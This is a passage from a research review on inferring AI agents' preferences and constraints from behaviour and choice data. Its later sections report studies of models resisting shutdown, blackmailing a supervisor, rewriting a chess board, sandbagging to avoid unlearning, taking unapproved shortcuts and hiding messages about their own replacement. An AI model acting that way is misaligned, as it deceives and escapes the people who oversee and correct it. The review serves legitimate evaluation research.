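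With a software agent, the evaluator can also check the log. If the agent never opened the directory that contains the test file and didn't learn about the file in any other way, the evaluator should leave editing the file off the list of options. If the agent did open the directory, the evaluator still can't be sure that editing belongs on the list, because an agent can receive text without taking account of it, and language-model agents can hold false beliefs about what they are able to do.

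### Inferring the constraints from the behaviour

An evaluator who already knows what the agent wants can instead use its behaviour to infer which options it didn't have. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two bridges. An agent gets more reward the faster it reaches its goal, and the lower bridge is the shorter route, but an expert takes the upper one. An observer who knows the reward can conclude that something must be wrong with the lower bridge, even without knowing that a lion is sitting on it.

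The method looks for the set of forbidden states and actions that makes the observed runs most likely. If C is that set, a run τ with total reward r(τ) that avoids C has the probability

$$P(\tau \mid C) = \frac{e^{r(\tau)/\sigma}}{Z_C},$$

where Z_C is the sum of the same exponential over all runs that avoid C. Forbidding something the expert did makes the data impossible. Forbidding a lucrative route that the expert never took makes Z_C smaller, and so makes the observed runs more likely.

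Suppose a coding agent repairs the program in five runs out of five, and the evaluator is certain that the agent's reward for editing the test is 2 higher than its reward for repairing the program. At temperature 1, five repairs have a probability of about 1 in 42,000 if the agent could edit the test, and a probability of 1 if it couldn't. The evaluator will conclude that something prevents editing. But if the reward for repair is actually 2 higher, five repairs have a probability of 53% even with no constraint. So the conclusion depends almost entirely on the reward the evaluator assumed.

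Even in that second case, forbidding edits raises the probability from 53% to 100%. Maximum likelihood on its own always favours forbidding whatever the agent didn't do, so Anwar and colleagues add a term that favours fewer constraints. Their constraint is a neural network that estimates whether each action is permitted in each state. In training, a simulated agent first learns to maximise the known reward within the current constraints. The network then learns to forbid what this agent does and the expert doesn't, and the two steps repeat.

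In simulations, agents trained this way matched the expert. The learned constraints also worked for robots with different bodies. A constraint against going too far backwards, learned from a four-legged robot, was applied to a simple point-shaped robot and to a four-legged one with two disabled legs, and both performed at expert level. Two comparison methods also prevented all violations in this test, but they forbade so much that the robots received less reward than robots that ignored the constraint.

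In another test by Anwar and colleagues, an agent was supposed to drive clockwise around a track and got a reward of 3 each time it moved onto a marked tile. It could earn more by stepping back and forth on one tile, but the expert drove around properly. The method learned a constraint that stopped the cheating, although nothing in the environment had prevented the expert from cheating. The stated reward just didn't match what the designers wanted. The method turns any difference between the assumed reward and the observed behaviour into a constraint, whether the difference comes from a locked door, a rule or a preference that the evaluator left out. Anwar and colleagues describe user preferences as constraints that an expert imposes on itself. Treating preferences as constraints is harmless when training a well-behaved robot, but it would give the wrong answer to an evaluator who wants to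 know why an agent leaves the test alone.

The method also covers only absolute prohibitions, and its formula holds only where actions have predictable results. *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Baert, Mazzaglia and colleagues, 2023) extends the approach to environments with an element of chance. Baert and colleagues point out that the states an expert never visits include some that are forbidden and some that merely offer little reward, and that inverse reinforcement learning without constraints doesn't distinguish between them. An observer who knows the reward can see which of the unvisited states would have been worth visiting.

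How precisely an observer can locate a constraint depends on whether the expert ever runs up against it. Papadimitriou and Li (2023), in *Constraint Inference in Control Tasks from Expert Demonstrations via Inverse Optimization*, consider limits that form straight boundaries. On a flat surface, two points where the expert touches a wall determine the wall's line. They show that exact recovery works in general if the observer knows how many limits there are and when each one binds, and sees enough independent points on each. They call these assumptions strong and offer an approximate method for cases where they fail. For a coding agent, permission errors would provide such points of contact, but only if the agent tries to access the restricted file.

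### Inferring reward and constraint together

An evaluator of an AI agent usually knows neither the reward nor all of the constraints. Jang, Song and Park (2023), in *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition*, try to infer both. Many pairs of reward and constraint lead to the same behaviour, so they need some rule for choosing among them. They first fit one overall reward to the demonstrations and then split it into two parts:

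$$r = r_{\text{task}} + r_{\text{residual}}.$$

The task reward must come from a space that the researchers define in advance using hand-picked features. The method picks the reward in that space whose policy is closest to the observed one. Whatever that reward can't account for is the residual, which the researchers treat as a soft constraint, in effect a penalty.

They tested this on a simulated tray that had to carry an object to a target without tilting it by more than 15 degrees. The task features were the positions of the tray and the target, so the residual had to capture anything related to tilting. After 32 demonstrations with a bar-shaped object, the method succeeded in up to 89.1% of new trials, including trials with objects it had not seen. Anwar and colleagues' method, which takes the task reward as given, succeeded far less often with new objects. A real robot arm trained with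 a bar could also carry a T-shaped object.

The results suggest that the split can be useful for building robots, but an evaluator can't use it to determine whether a coding agent's restraint is a preference. Suppose the overall reward gives 2 for passing the tests and takes away 3 for editing them. If passing is the only task feature, the penalty of 3 goes into the residual and counts as a constraint. If the researcher adds editing to the task features, the same penalty counts as part of what the agent wants. The data are identical in both cases, so the researcher's choice of features decides the question.

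*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) uses differences between agents as additional evidence about constraints. If agents with different preferences all avoid something, it is more likely to be a constraint. Drivers, for example, differ in caution and preferred routes, but all face the same speed limits. In the paper's main example, two simulated experts cross a grid of 36 squares. One likes grass, the other likes rocks, and neither can enter water. The method receives 20 unlabelled paths, sorts them by type of expert, and infers a reward for each type. It also marks unvisited squares as forbidden, as long as doing so makes all the paths sufficiently more likely.

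The method found the water, but also marked ordinary squares as forbidden because neither expert had visited them. Over 50 repetitions, it found about 96% of the forbidden squares on average, and about 87% of the squares it marked were really forbidden. Treating all the paths as the work of a single type of expert gave figures of 94% and 86%, so the different preferences added little information about the constraints here. The method also requires the number of types in advance and handles only absolute prohibitions.

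The idea still seems useful for coding agents, where an evaluator can create the differences on purpose. If several models leave a test alone, including one the evaluator told to edit it, the runtime is a more likely explanation than a shared preference. This holds only if the instructed model follows such instructions and knows where the file is. If it edits the test, the others probably could have too, provided they had the same permissions and knew about the file.

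Learning constraints from behaviour is still an active area of research, mostly aimed at making robots and other controlled systems safe. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) and *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026) both address constraints that nobody has written down. Researchers still commonly assume that the reward is known. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) includes this assumption in its definition of the problem and uses demonstrations of several tasks, each with its own known reward. Using several tasks helps because a route that is useless for one may be the best for another, so an expert who avoids it in both probably has a reason other than the reward. The corresponding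 experiment for a coding agent would include tasks where editing the test is plainly right, such as when the user asks for a correction to the test itself. An agent that still leaves the file alone probably can't edit it or doesn't know that it can.

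## Measuring a language model's preferences with set choices

Evaluators can avoid some of the uncertainty about an agent's options by writing the options into the prompt. For example, they can tell a model that its program fails a test, ask whether it would rather (A) edit the test or (B) ask a person, and tell it to answer with one letter. The model then sees both options, and evaluators can repeat the question thousands of times with one detail changed. But the model doesn't carry out its choice, so evaluators have to test separately whether it acts the way it answers.

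A list in a prompt is also a weak constraint, because the model can still produce any token in its vocabulary. Buchanan and Foster (2026) found in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B gave about a quarter of its probability to tokens other than the permitted letters.

In a forced choice, the evaluator accepts only A or B. For example, a model might have to choose between editing a test and asking a person about it. A model that picks asking half the time may find the options equally good, may need more information to compare them, or may always pick the first option while the evaluator shuffles the order. If the evaluator accepts other answers, the model can report indifference with "both are equally good" or decline to rank the options as described with "it depends". A small improvement to one option can also help distinguish indifference from an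 inability to compare. If the model ranks editing and asking equally, a promise that the person will reply at once should make it choose asking. If it can't compare them without knowing who owns the test, it may still be unable to after that promise.

Researchers disagree about whether to offer these extra answers. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026), which studies models' preferences among films, defends forced choice on the grounds that developers train models to hedge when asked for a value judgement, so a neutral answer may be a trained habit that hides a preference. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, object that forced choice merges the strength of a preference, indifference and uncertainty into a single outcome. An evaluator can check for hedging by including pairs in which one option is plainly better. A model that answers "equal"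 on those pairs is probably hedging.

### Why a one-token answer fits the logit model

A language model gives every token i in its vocabulary a score u_i(x), called a logit, which depends on the prompt x. It then draws the next token by the softmax choice rule, which economists call the conditional logit model, with logits in place of utilities. When a choice is a single token, the temperature in the rule is the model's sampling temperature, τ.

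Buchanan and Foster prove that drawing a token this way is equivalent to adding noise to each logit and taking the highest total:

$$U_i = u_i(x) + \tau\,\epsilon_i,$$

where the ε's are independent draws from a standard Gumbel distribution. With people, economists have to estimate the u's from many choices. With a model whose weights are public, an evaluator can read them after running the prompt once. If the logit for "ask" is 2 above the logit for "edit", the model picks "ask" over "edit" 88% of the time at temperature 1 and 98% at temperature 0.5, but the gap is 2 in both cases. For models that companies keep closed, the evaluator still has to estimate the gap from repeated answers.

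The equivalence holds for any token, even the choice between "the" and "a", so it doesn't show that a model has preferences. Logits are useful as utilities only if they stay consistent across prompts. Buchanan and Foster test this with six diagnostics, using choices between two investment portfolios that differ in expected return and risk (the standard deviation of the return). They test twelve models that answer without a separate reasoning stage, most of them small or fairly old.

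| Diagnostic | What it checks | Lowest and highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | the model answers with a permitted letter | 0.76 to 1.00 |
| Reflexivity | two identical portfolios have equal probability | 0.00 to 0.84 |
| Monotonicity | the model favours a portfolio with more return and less risk | 1.00 for all |
| Transitivity | choices from separate pairs don't form cycles | 0.86 to 1.00 |
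| Continuity | as a portfolio gradually improves, the model passes through indifference on the way to preferring it | 1.00 for all |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | adding a third portfolio that is worse than both leaves the odds between the first two unchanged | 0.12 to 0.92 |

The models did well on tests of return and risk but badly on tests of features that should make no difference. A reflexivity score near zero means a model almost always picks the same letter when both letters stand for the same portfolio. On the independence test, a score of 0.12 corresponds to a shift in the odds by a factor of about 15, and a score of 0.92 to a factor of about 1.2. Such a shift is a form of menu dependence, but a portfolio that is worse in every respect doesn't seem to carry the kind of information that Sen's offer of cocaine did.

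### How order and wording change the estimate

Buchanan and Foster correct for position by posing each question twice with the options swapped. Suppose a model's score for asking is 0.4 above its score for editing, and whichever option comes first gets a bonus of 1. The first option leads by 1.4 when it is asking and by 0.6 when it is editing, so at a low temperature the model picks the first option both times. Half the difference between these leads is 0.4, the part of the gap that comes from the content.

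The researchers use corrected gaps for the last four diagnostics in the table, so a model can score 1 on transitivity even if its actual answers form cycles. Their appendix also shows that position affects choices between portfolios that differ. In the seven models with public weights, position never decided the answer when one portfolio was better on both return and risk, but it decided 14% of the pairs that required trading return against risk, and 42% of those in which the two portfolios had about the same estimated utility. This contradicts the researchers' claim that position matters only when the portfolios are identical and therefore has no economic cost.

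To measure attitudes to risk, Buchanan and Foster assume that a portfolio with expected return μ and standard deviation s has the utility

$$V = \mu - \beta\,(\mu^2 + s^2),$$

where β here stands for risk aversion, not for a discount factor. A second number, κ, converts differences in V into differences in logits. All twelve models were risk averse, with estimates of β from 0.0031 for Alibaba's Qwen 3 8B to 0.0114 for Mistral AI's Ministral 3 8B. Suppose one portfolio returns 5% with a standard deviation of 10%, and another returns 12% with a standard deviation of 30%. A model prefers the riskier one if its β is below 0.0076, so Qwen would choose it more often than not and Ministral would not.

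The estimates separate a model's risk aversion (β) from how sharply it chooses (κ), whereas a raw choice rate combines the two. Google's Gemma 4 31B and Llama 3.1 70B have almost the same β, 0.0045 and 0.0048, but Gemma's κ is about nine times larger. Ignoring position effects, the estimates imply that Gemma picks the riskier portfolio in this example 99% of the time and Llama 60%. Those rates alone would wrongly suggest that Llama is far more risk-averse.

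However, β also depends on the prompt's wording. When Buchanan and Foster rephrased the prompt without changing any portfolio, Ministral's estimate fell from 0.0114 to 0.0043, low enough for the model to prefer the riskier portfolio above. Llama 3.1 8B's estimate fell from 0.0091, the second-highest of the twelve, to 0.00015 when the prompt presented the same numbers in a compact layout. Gemma 4's stayed between 0.0044 and 0.0050. The nearly fourfold spread across model families therefore applies to one wording, and some models would rank differently under another.

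Reasoning before answering didn't solve the problem either. In a test on four models, reasoning made the bonus for the first position much larger in three and reversed it in the fourth.

Buchanan and Foster also tested their method on models whose preferences they had set. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B towards a β of 0.0001 and another towards 0.0045, and on new menus they estimated 0.000087 and 0.00456. (By the reported standard errors, both targets lie slightly outside the 95% confidence intervals, although the paper says they lie inside.) The method can evidently find a risk attitude that was deliberately trained into a model. This doesn't show that an ordinary model has a risk attitude that stays the same when the question changes, and some of these models seem not to have one.

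### Stated and revealed preferences

In language model research, a "stated preference" is what a model endorses in the abstract, and a "revealed preference" is what it picks in a described situation. A model might rank honesty above helpfulness when asked about the two values, but then choose to fake a test pass in a story about an impatient user. Mahajan and colleagues investigated how much the gap between stated and revealed preferences depends on the answers the evaluator allows.

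The researchers studied 24 models and 16 values, such as truthfulness, privacy and creativity. To measure stated preferences, they asked each model about every pair of values in five wordings. To measure revealed preferences, they used 3,000 two-action moral dilemmas from an existing dataset, in which another language model had already labelled the values that support each action. Each choice counted as a win for the values behind the chosen action and a loss for those behind the other. The researchers converted these wins and losses into Elo ratings, as in chess. They then compared the stated and revealed rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, around 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones.

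| Stated preferences | Revealed preferences | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| forced choice | forced choice | varies widely; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| "equal" and "depends" allowed | forced choice | higher across models; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| "equal" and "depends" allowed | "equal" and "depends" allowed | near zero or negative for many models |

When they could, the models gave a neutral answer to between 48% and 100% of the questions about abstract values. The researchers left these answers out of the rankings, which probably explains why the correlation rose. If a model has a firm view on half of the pairs and answers the rest according to position or wording, forced choices mix the two kinds of answer, and allowing neutrality removes many of the weak ones. Much of the apparent gap between Llama 3.1 405B's words and choices therefore came from forcing it to rank values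 it had no firm preference between. But the figure of 0.7 describes only the preferences that remain, and it doesn't show what the model will do when two values it declined to rank conflict.

In the condition shown in the last row, many models answered "depends" or "equal" to most dilemmas, and some variants of Mistral's models did so for nearly all of them. Their revealed rankings therefore rest on the few dilemmas where they chose an option. Mahajan and colleagues call the correlation unreliable in this condition, so the near-zero correlations don't show that models act against their values.

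They also put each model's stated ranking into its instructions and told it to follow that order in the dilemmas. This rarely brought the model's choices closer to its ranking, and the agreement got worse for all of Anthropic's Claude models. This suggests that the gap doesn't arise merely because models lose track of their priorities in a detailed story. It may arise because the abstract questions are mostly about which value should take priority in general, and a model can answer them with a sensible rule that it doesn't think fits a particular case.

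Even the "revealed" preferences here are answers to questions about a story. Finding out what a model does over many steps with real tools requires a different kind of test.

### The dispute over coherent values

The best-known claim about preferences in language models comes from *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025). The researchers presented 23 models with pairs drawn from 500 short descriptions of outcomes and made them choose one from each pair. They then fitted a Thurstonian model, which gives each outcome i a score θ_i and assumes that the language model picks i over j whenever

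$$\theta_i + \epsilon_i > \theta_j + \epsilon_j,$$

where the noise terms have normal distributions. This differs from the logit model mainly in the shape of the noise. Mazeika and colleagues found that a single set of scores described the choices well, and that it did so better for larger and more capable models. They conclude that coherent value systems emerge in these models as they grow. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #48*, which summarises the work, presents it as a challenge to the view that a model's outputs merely reflect biases in its training data.

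Forced choices can still reflect a model's indifference. If an indifferent model always picks the first option, it will choose each outcome half the time when the evaluator averages over both orders, and the fit will correctly give the two outcomes equal scores. But a model that follows a firm ranking in half of all contexts and its reverse in the other half also produces an even split. The two cases look the same in data from one pair, so critics examine how consistent the choices are across pairs.

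*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) makes the most direct objection. Mazeika and colleagues treat leftover inconsistencies as noise around one ranking, but the later paper argues that the inconsistencies have a structure which such noise can't produce. It tests a condition called strong stochastic transitivity. If p_ij is the probability of choosing i over j, and both p_ij and p_jk are at least one half, then

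$$p_{ik} \ge \max(p_{ij},\, p_{jk}).$$

Suppose a model chooses repair over asking 80% of the time and asking over editing 70% of the time. It should then choose repair over editing at least 80% of the time. If it does so only 60% of the time, it breaks the condition, even though it still chooses repair more often than editing. The paper reports violations that sampling error doesn't explain, for instance in the moral choices of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. They remained after the researchers controlled for the system prompt, the order of the options and their labels.

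The single-ranking view can be partly defended, because the condition can fail when some outcomes have noisier scores than others. The paper treats the condition as a consequence of every model with scores and noise. Suppose repair has an average score of 2, asking 1 and editing 0. The scores for asking and editing hardly vary, but the score for repair has a standard deviation of 3, perhaps because it is based on a different imagined program each time. The language model then breaks the condition despite having one ranking, because it picks asking over editing almost always, but repair over asking only 63% of the time and repair over editing only 75%.

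A cycle would be harder to explain this way. Suppose a model follows one of three rankings at random: repair, edit, ask; edit, ask, repair; or ask, repair, edit. It then prefers repair to editing, editing to asking, and asking to repair, each two thirds of the time. Independent normal noise around a single ranking never produces this, because the higher-scoring option always wins more than half of the comparisons. The paper's finding that several latent orderings predict choices better than one also doesn't depend on the disputed condition.

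Later evidence also supports part of the original claim. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure on seven newer models, with separate questions about religions, animals, countries and policies. A single ranking predicted 94.4% of the choices set aside for testing, and at least 88.9% for every model and topic. This accuracy is compatible with the violations. In the example where the model chooses repair over editing only 60% of the time, one ranking still predicts the more common choice in every pair. High accuracy shows that a ranking exists for most purposes, but the violations suggest that departures from it aren't purely random.

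The same paper also uses the fitted rankings in behavioural experiments and reports a gap between utility and behaviour, so a ranking that predicts further answers to the same kind of question may not predict much else. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) likewise argues that deployment context reshapes a model's preferences. The claim also seems weaker for amounts than for rankings. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026), Ford, Bahk and colleagues asked six models for numerical judgements, such as how much a person would pay for a flight, an apartment or a hotel. No single utility function could reproduce the answers. These judgements concerned other people's preferences, though, so they are only indirect evidence of what a model itself prefers.

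The finding about scale has another possible explanation. A more capable model may answer more consistently just because it is better at recognising which of two outcomes most people would call preferable. Choices from a list can't show whether the resulting ranking also guides what the model does.

### Validity tests for answers without a key

A question about preferences has no correct answer to check a model's response against. Economists have long had this problem with surveys about goods that nobody sells, such as clean rivers. In *Validity Without Ground Truth*, Alexander and Kling (2026) propose using the economists' methods on language models. The main idea is to test whether answers change when something relevant changes, and whether different ways of asking lead to the same conclusion.

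Researchers gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI a published survey about water quality in American river basins. The prompt told the model to advise a four-person household on whether to vote for a policy that would charge it a yearly tax for five years. They varied the tax from $20 to $3,000, the household's income, the size of the improvement and the region it covered, and collected 16,200 votes. They defined a policy's value as the lowest tax at which fewer than half of the votes were yes.

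Support should fall as the tax rises. For a household with an income of $75,000, Claude Haiku 4.5 voted yes in all 600 runs of the first round, including those with a tax of $3,000. GPT-4o mini still voted yes 87% of the time at that tax, while support from the two newest models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, had fallen to 0% and 8%.

Haiku had the highest yes rate, and it stayed flat as the price rose. This could mean that Haiku values clean water at more than $3,000, or that it says yes regardless of price. The researchers also asked some of the models to name the highest tax worth paying for a household with an income of $100,000. Haiku's median answers were between $575 and $1,650, so its votes don't seem to reflect a very high value. One possible cause of the flat response is a bias towards "yes". Alexander and Kling didn't swap the order of the two answers, and they note that this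 could have made the curves flat.

Other tests checked whether the models valued a larger good at least as much as a smaller one it contained. All the models did well when the size of the improvement varied. But in five of eight comparisons, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o valued cleaning a whole region less than cleaning the local watershed inside it. Sonnet 5 and Terra passed every comparison that the researchers could score, although the $3,000 tax limit made some of these easy to pass.

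A model can pass even if its values are wrong. For a household earning $75,000, Sonnet 5's values averaged about four times those of the people who took the original survey, and Terra's about six times. Alexander and Kling point out that a model could also pass by applying a rule of thumb, such as a fixed share of income with a discount for distance. The model was advising a household, so its votes show what it recommends, which may differ from what it would choose for itself.

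An evaluator could ask a coding agent similar questions. If the agent says it would rather ask a person than edit a test, its answer should depend on how long the person takes to reply and how important the test is. An agent that gives the same answer whether a reply takes a minute or a month may have a very strong preference, or may be repeating a learned phrase. Asking the agent for the longest wait it would accept would help the evaluator distinguish between the two.

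### Estimating preferences and errors together

Even an agent with a stable ranking makes mistakes, and a choice rate doesn't show how many of its choices are mistakes. Suppose a coding agent edits the test in 12% of runs and repairs the program in the rest. Under the softmax rule at temperature 1, it values repair 2 units more than editing. But the agent might instead pick between the two at random in 24% of runs and always repair the program in the others. It would then also edit the test in 12% of runs, however strongly it preferred repair. The evaluator can separate these explanations by doubling the difference between the two options' value to the agent. The editing rate should fall to about 2% under the first explanation and stay at 12% under the second.

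Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, build several such errors into one model and estimate them together with the preferences. Their choice rule is

$$P(a \mid s) = (1-\varepsilon)\big[(1-\omega)\,p_{\text{full}}(a \mid s) + \omega\,p_{\text{one}}(a \mid s)\big] + \frac{\varepsilon}{|A(s)|}.$$

Here ε is the probability of a lapse, in which the agent picks at random from the available actions A(s), and ω is the probability that it looks only one step ahead. Both p's are softmax rules, one based on planning to the end of the game and the other on the next step alone. They include one parameter for how precisely the agent chooses and another for its tendency to repeat its last action. Planning to the end also uses a discount factor. The preferences are weights on the agent's own payoff, its partner's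 payoff, the inequality between the two payoffs and an effect on the environment.

The researchers had three models play three short games with a scripted partner whose strategy the prompt disclosed. In one game, a player could give up tokens for a shared benefit. If each token given returns 0.6 to the giver and 0.8 to the partner, for example, a player who cares only about its own payoff loses 0.4 per token, while one who cares equally about both payoffs gains from giving. But a player may also give little because it failed to think ahead to how the partner will respond, so a low rate of giving doesn't by itself indicate selfishness.

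The same models also answered 15 sets of standard questions about sharing money and protecting the environment. Without instructions about what to value, they gave their partner's payoff as much weight as their own in these questions, but considered almost only their own in the games. They also gave the environment much less weight in the games. The difference remained in the final round, where there is nothing left to plan for, so Abels and colleagues conclude that poor planning alone can't explain it. The models' preferences may still be the same in both settings, since a model may treat a game as a request to score well.

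Good results for others didn't always indicate concern for them. In a shared-resource game, the models often left their partner with substantial earnings even though the estimated weight on the partner's payoff was close to zero. Taking too much lowered a player's own return, so even a selfish player had a reason to take less.

Abels and colleagues then told the models what to value, using 24 different descriptions. The estimates broadly matched the instructions, but not in every game. Models told to care only about the environment had an average environmental weight of 0.99 in a game about preventing a collective loss and 0.42 in the game about the shared resource. The joint model predicted choices in new scenarios better than a model that assumed the intended preferences and fitted only the errors, and better than one that fitted the preferences and assumed almost no errors.

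The separation depends on the researchers' assumptions about the form of the utility function and the kinds of error, and they say it isn't unique, which is the problem Armstrong and Mindermann raised. The estimates start from the assumption that the agent usually plans ahead and chooses well, and depart from that assumption only if the data require it. Each game and each description of what to value had only one wording, so it isn't known whether the weights would change much under the kind of rephrasing that cut Ministral's estimated risk aversion by more than half.

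## Testing whether the scenario or the model explains an agent's conduct

Researchers build scenarios in which a model has tools, a task and something to gain from breaking a rule, then record what it does. Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes two well-known examples. In one, an experiment by Lynch and colleagues (2025), Anthropic's Claude 4 had access to fictional emails from which it could infer that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

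In a study that first appeared in 2025, Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems. Partway through, they told each model that its next request for a problem would start a script that shut it down. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, avoided the shutdown and kept answering questions in 88% to 95% of runs.

These models may place some value on staying in operation. But researchers may also be able to get a model to do almost anything by writing a suitable scenario. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) argue that much of this research can't distinguish between these explanations. They work at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, and they compare the field to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. Those attempts looked successful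 until the psychologist Herb Terrace reviewed recordings of his chimpanzee and found that the trainers had been prompting the expected signs without noticing.

Summerfield and colleagues' main complaint is that studies often lack a hypothesis and a control condition. Many report only that models sometimes fall short of perfect behaviour, which is true of any system that makes random errors. One study of models playing chess against a strong program counted unexpected moves as hacking the game, although an unexpected move may just be a bad one. Summerfield and colleagues accept that o3 hacked the game, as it tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games, but DeepSeek's R1 did so in 8%.

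They also suggest a harmless counterpart to the shutdown experiment. If researchers tell a model to recommend one dessert but also say that another is better, it may waver between them. A model told to finish its maths problems and also to allow its own shutdown faces the same kind of conflict, but its wavering looks like a desire to survive.

The demonstrations are still useful evidence. Nobody told Claude to blackmail the supervisor, and one failure is enough to show a developer that a safeguard can fail. Rare behaviour is also hard to find without looking for it. Summerfield and colleagues acknowledge that the complaint about controls doesn't apply equally to every study. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, point out that Lynch and colleagues did compare versions of their scenarios with and without a threat to the model or a conflict of goals.

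### Whether the agents had a reasonable way out

According to Summerfield and colleagues, the supplementary material of the blackmail study acknowledges that the story ruled out other ways of reaching the goal and put the model under strong pressure. The model could still have accepted the shutdown, so it didn't have to blackmail anyone. But its choice shows at most that it ranked blackmail above giving up in that story, not what it would have done if it could have appealed to another manager.

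Researchers can measure how much a closed route affects an agent's conduct. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten models seven computing tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one task, the agent has to keep a cloud service running at full speed despite a budget shortfall. The official procedure is to scale services down and request an extension, and the shortcut is to move credits from another team without the finance department's approval.

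When the rules forbade the shortcut and the official procedure worked, the agents took the shortcut in 4 of 210 runs. When the researchers made it impossible to finish by the official procedure, the agents took it in 37 of 210. So most of the shortcuts in the second condition happened because the official procedure no longer worked. But in the other 173 runs the agents didn't take the shortcut, even though this usually meant not finishing the task. In the budget task, GPT-5.5 reported the remaining shortfall and stopped, while GLM-5.1 took 500 credits from another team and described this as protecting the service. A test in which the official procedure worked could have missed this difference between the two models.

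A small follow-up with two Gemini models tested three ways of reducing this behaviour. With the honest route closed, the models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. That fell to 4 of 18 when the researchers added an official way to report the obstacle, much as cheating fell in Zhong and colleagues' experiment when agents could flag a broken task. But it also fell to 4 of 18 when the researchers instead reminded the models of the policy, and when they stated the policy's limits in the prompt. A reminder adds no option, so if misconduct drops after an evaluator adds a reporting route, the extra option isn't necessarily the cause.

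### Whether the instructions were clear

The shutdown experiment raises a different doubt, because the models had been told to complete a task and then learned that a shutdown would interrupt it. When the prompt included an instruction to comply with shutdown requests, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance was still 67% when the researchers told it to allow the shutdown even if this interfered with its task, and fell to 2% only when they said that this instruction took priority over any other.

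Thorstad also reports a follow-up by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which eliminated the resistance in three leading models by telling them how to comply as well as what took priority. The models complied even when the team told them that a more capable system would replace them. Thorstad adds that the original experiment covered a single task with no serious harm at stake, and that most of the resistance that remained after clearer instructions came from one of the thirteen models.

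These results suggest that the models put a clear shutdown order ahead of finishing the maths problems. They don't show that the models had no reason to resist. An agent can work out that it needs to keep running to finish its task, resist shutdown when its instructions don't settle which comes first, and comply when they put shutdown first. That could still cause trouble in ordinary use, where people seldom spell out which instruction takes priority. But wanting to finish the task is enough to explain this behaviour, even if the agent doesn't value its own survival.

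In *How to design environments for understanding model motives*, Gerson and Aditya examined deliberate underperformance, another supposed sign of self-preservation. They told R1 that they were evaluating it for deployment. According to a documentation file, a model scoring above 50% in arithmetic would undergo unlearning, a procedure for removing abilities, instead of being deployed. R1 can score close to 100%, but in about 60% of runs it scored 50% or less. In its reasoning, it often concluded from the wording that the user wanted a low score.

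Two revised versions of the scenario cut this rate to 6.5% and 4.2%, close to the rate of honest failures. Similar revisions cut o3's rate from 31.6% to zero. Gerson and Aditya conclude that confusion about the user's wishes fully explained the underperformance.

That may be too strong, because the revisions changed several things at once. Both revisions removed a sentence about deciding on deployment and made the documentation longer. One labelled the passage about consequences as something for models to ignore, and the other moved it to a list of past changes at the end of the file. A model that wanted to be deployed might have overlooked the passage, or taken the label as an order not to act on it. Changing only the sentence about deployment would be a cleaner test of what the model thought the user wanted.

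Fortune (2026) reports on a University of California study in which models acted to preserve other models. The researchers suggest that the models may have a general aversion to harming other agents, and the article also mentions that they may be imitating patterns in human writing. An evaluator could begin to separate these explanations by making the other model's shutdown plainly harmless, for example by keeping a copy that restarts the next day. An aversion to harm should then affect the models' behaviour much less. *Model Incrimination*, a paper presented at a machine-learning conference in 2026, argues that behaviour alone can't establish misalignment and offers six practice environments for investigating the causes of suspicious acts.

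### The Propensity Inference study

The largest attempt to answer the critics comes from UK AISI, where most of the critics work. Järviniemi and colleagues registered their research questions in advance and studied "unsanctioned behaviour", which broadly means that a model acts on its own in ways people would disapprove of. They avoid the word "misaligned" because it suggests that the behaviour comes from values that differ from ours.

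They built 11 environments, some of them variations on the same story. In one, an assistant decides which workplace messages a chief executive should see, and can leave out a message recommending that the company stop using the assistant. In another, a user asks the assistant to send an email opposing an urgent purchase of computer chips, and the assistant can fail to send it. In a third, the assistant reviews test transcripts from copies of itself and can recommend deployment even though the copies cheated. Other language models judged whether the behaviour occurred, using a written description for each environment.

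The researchers varied 12 factors. They call six of them strategic because those six affect whether an unsanctioned act would help an agent pursue a goal.

| Factor | What the researchers changed | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Goal instruction | whether the prompt gives the model a goal | strategic |
| Goal conflict | whether people in the scenario have goals that conflict with the model's | strategic |
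| Threat | replacement of the model, a lesser threat or none | strategic |
| Oversight | whether someone will review the model's actions | strategic |
| Efficacy | whether the unsanctioned act would achieve its effect | strategic |
| Reasoning privacy | what the prompt claims about who can read the model's reasoning | strategic |
| Instruction on misalignment | from encouraging creativity to forbidding misaligned acts | non-strategic |
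| Instruction on independence | from acting alone to deferring to people | non-strategic |
| Instruction on reasoning | how to think about the task | non-strategic |
| Filler | how much irrelevant material the scenario contains | non-strategic |
| Date | when the scenario takes place | non-strategic |
| Reasoning tag | the label that marks the model's reasoning | non-strategic |

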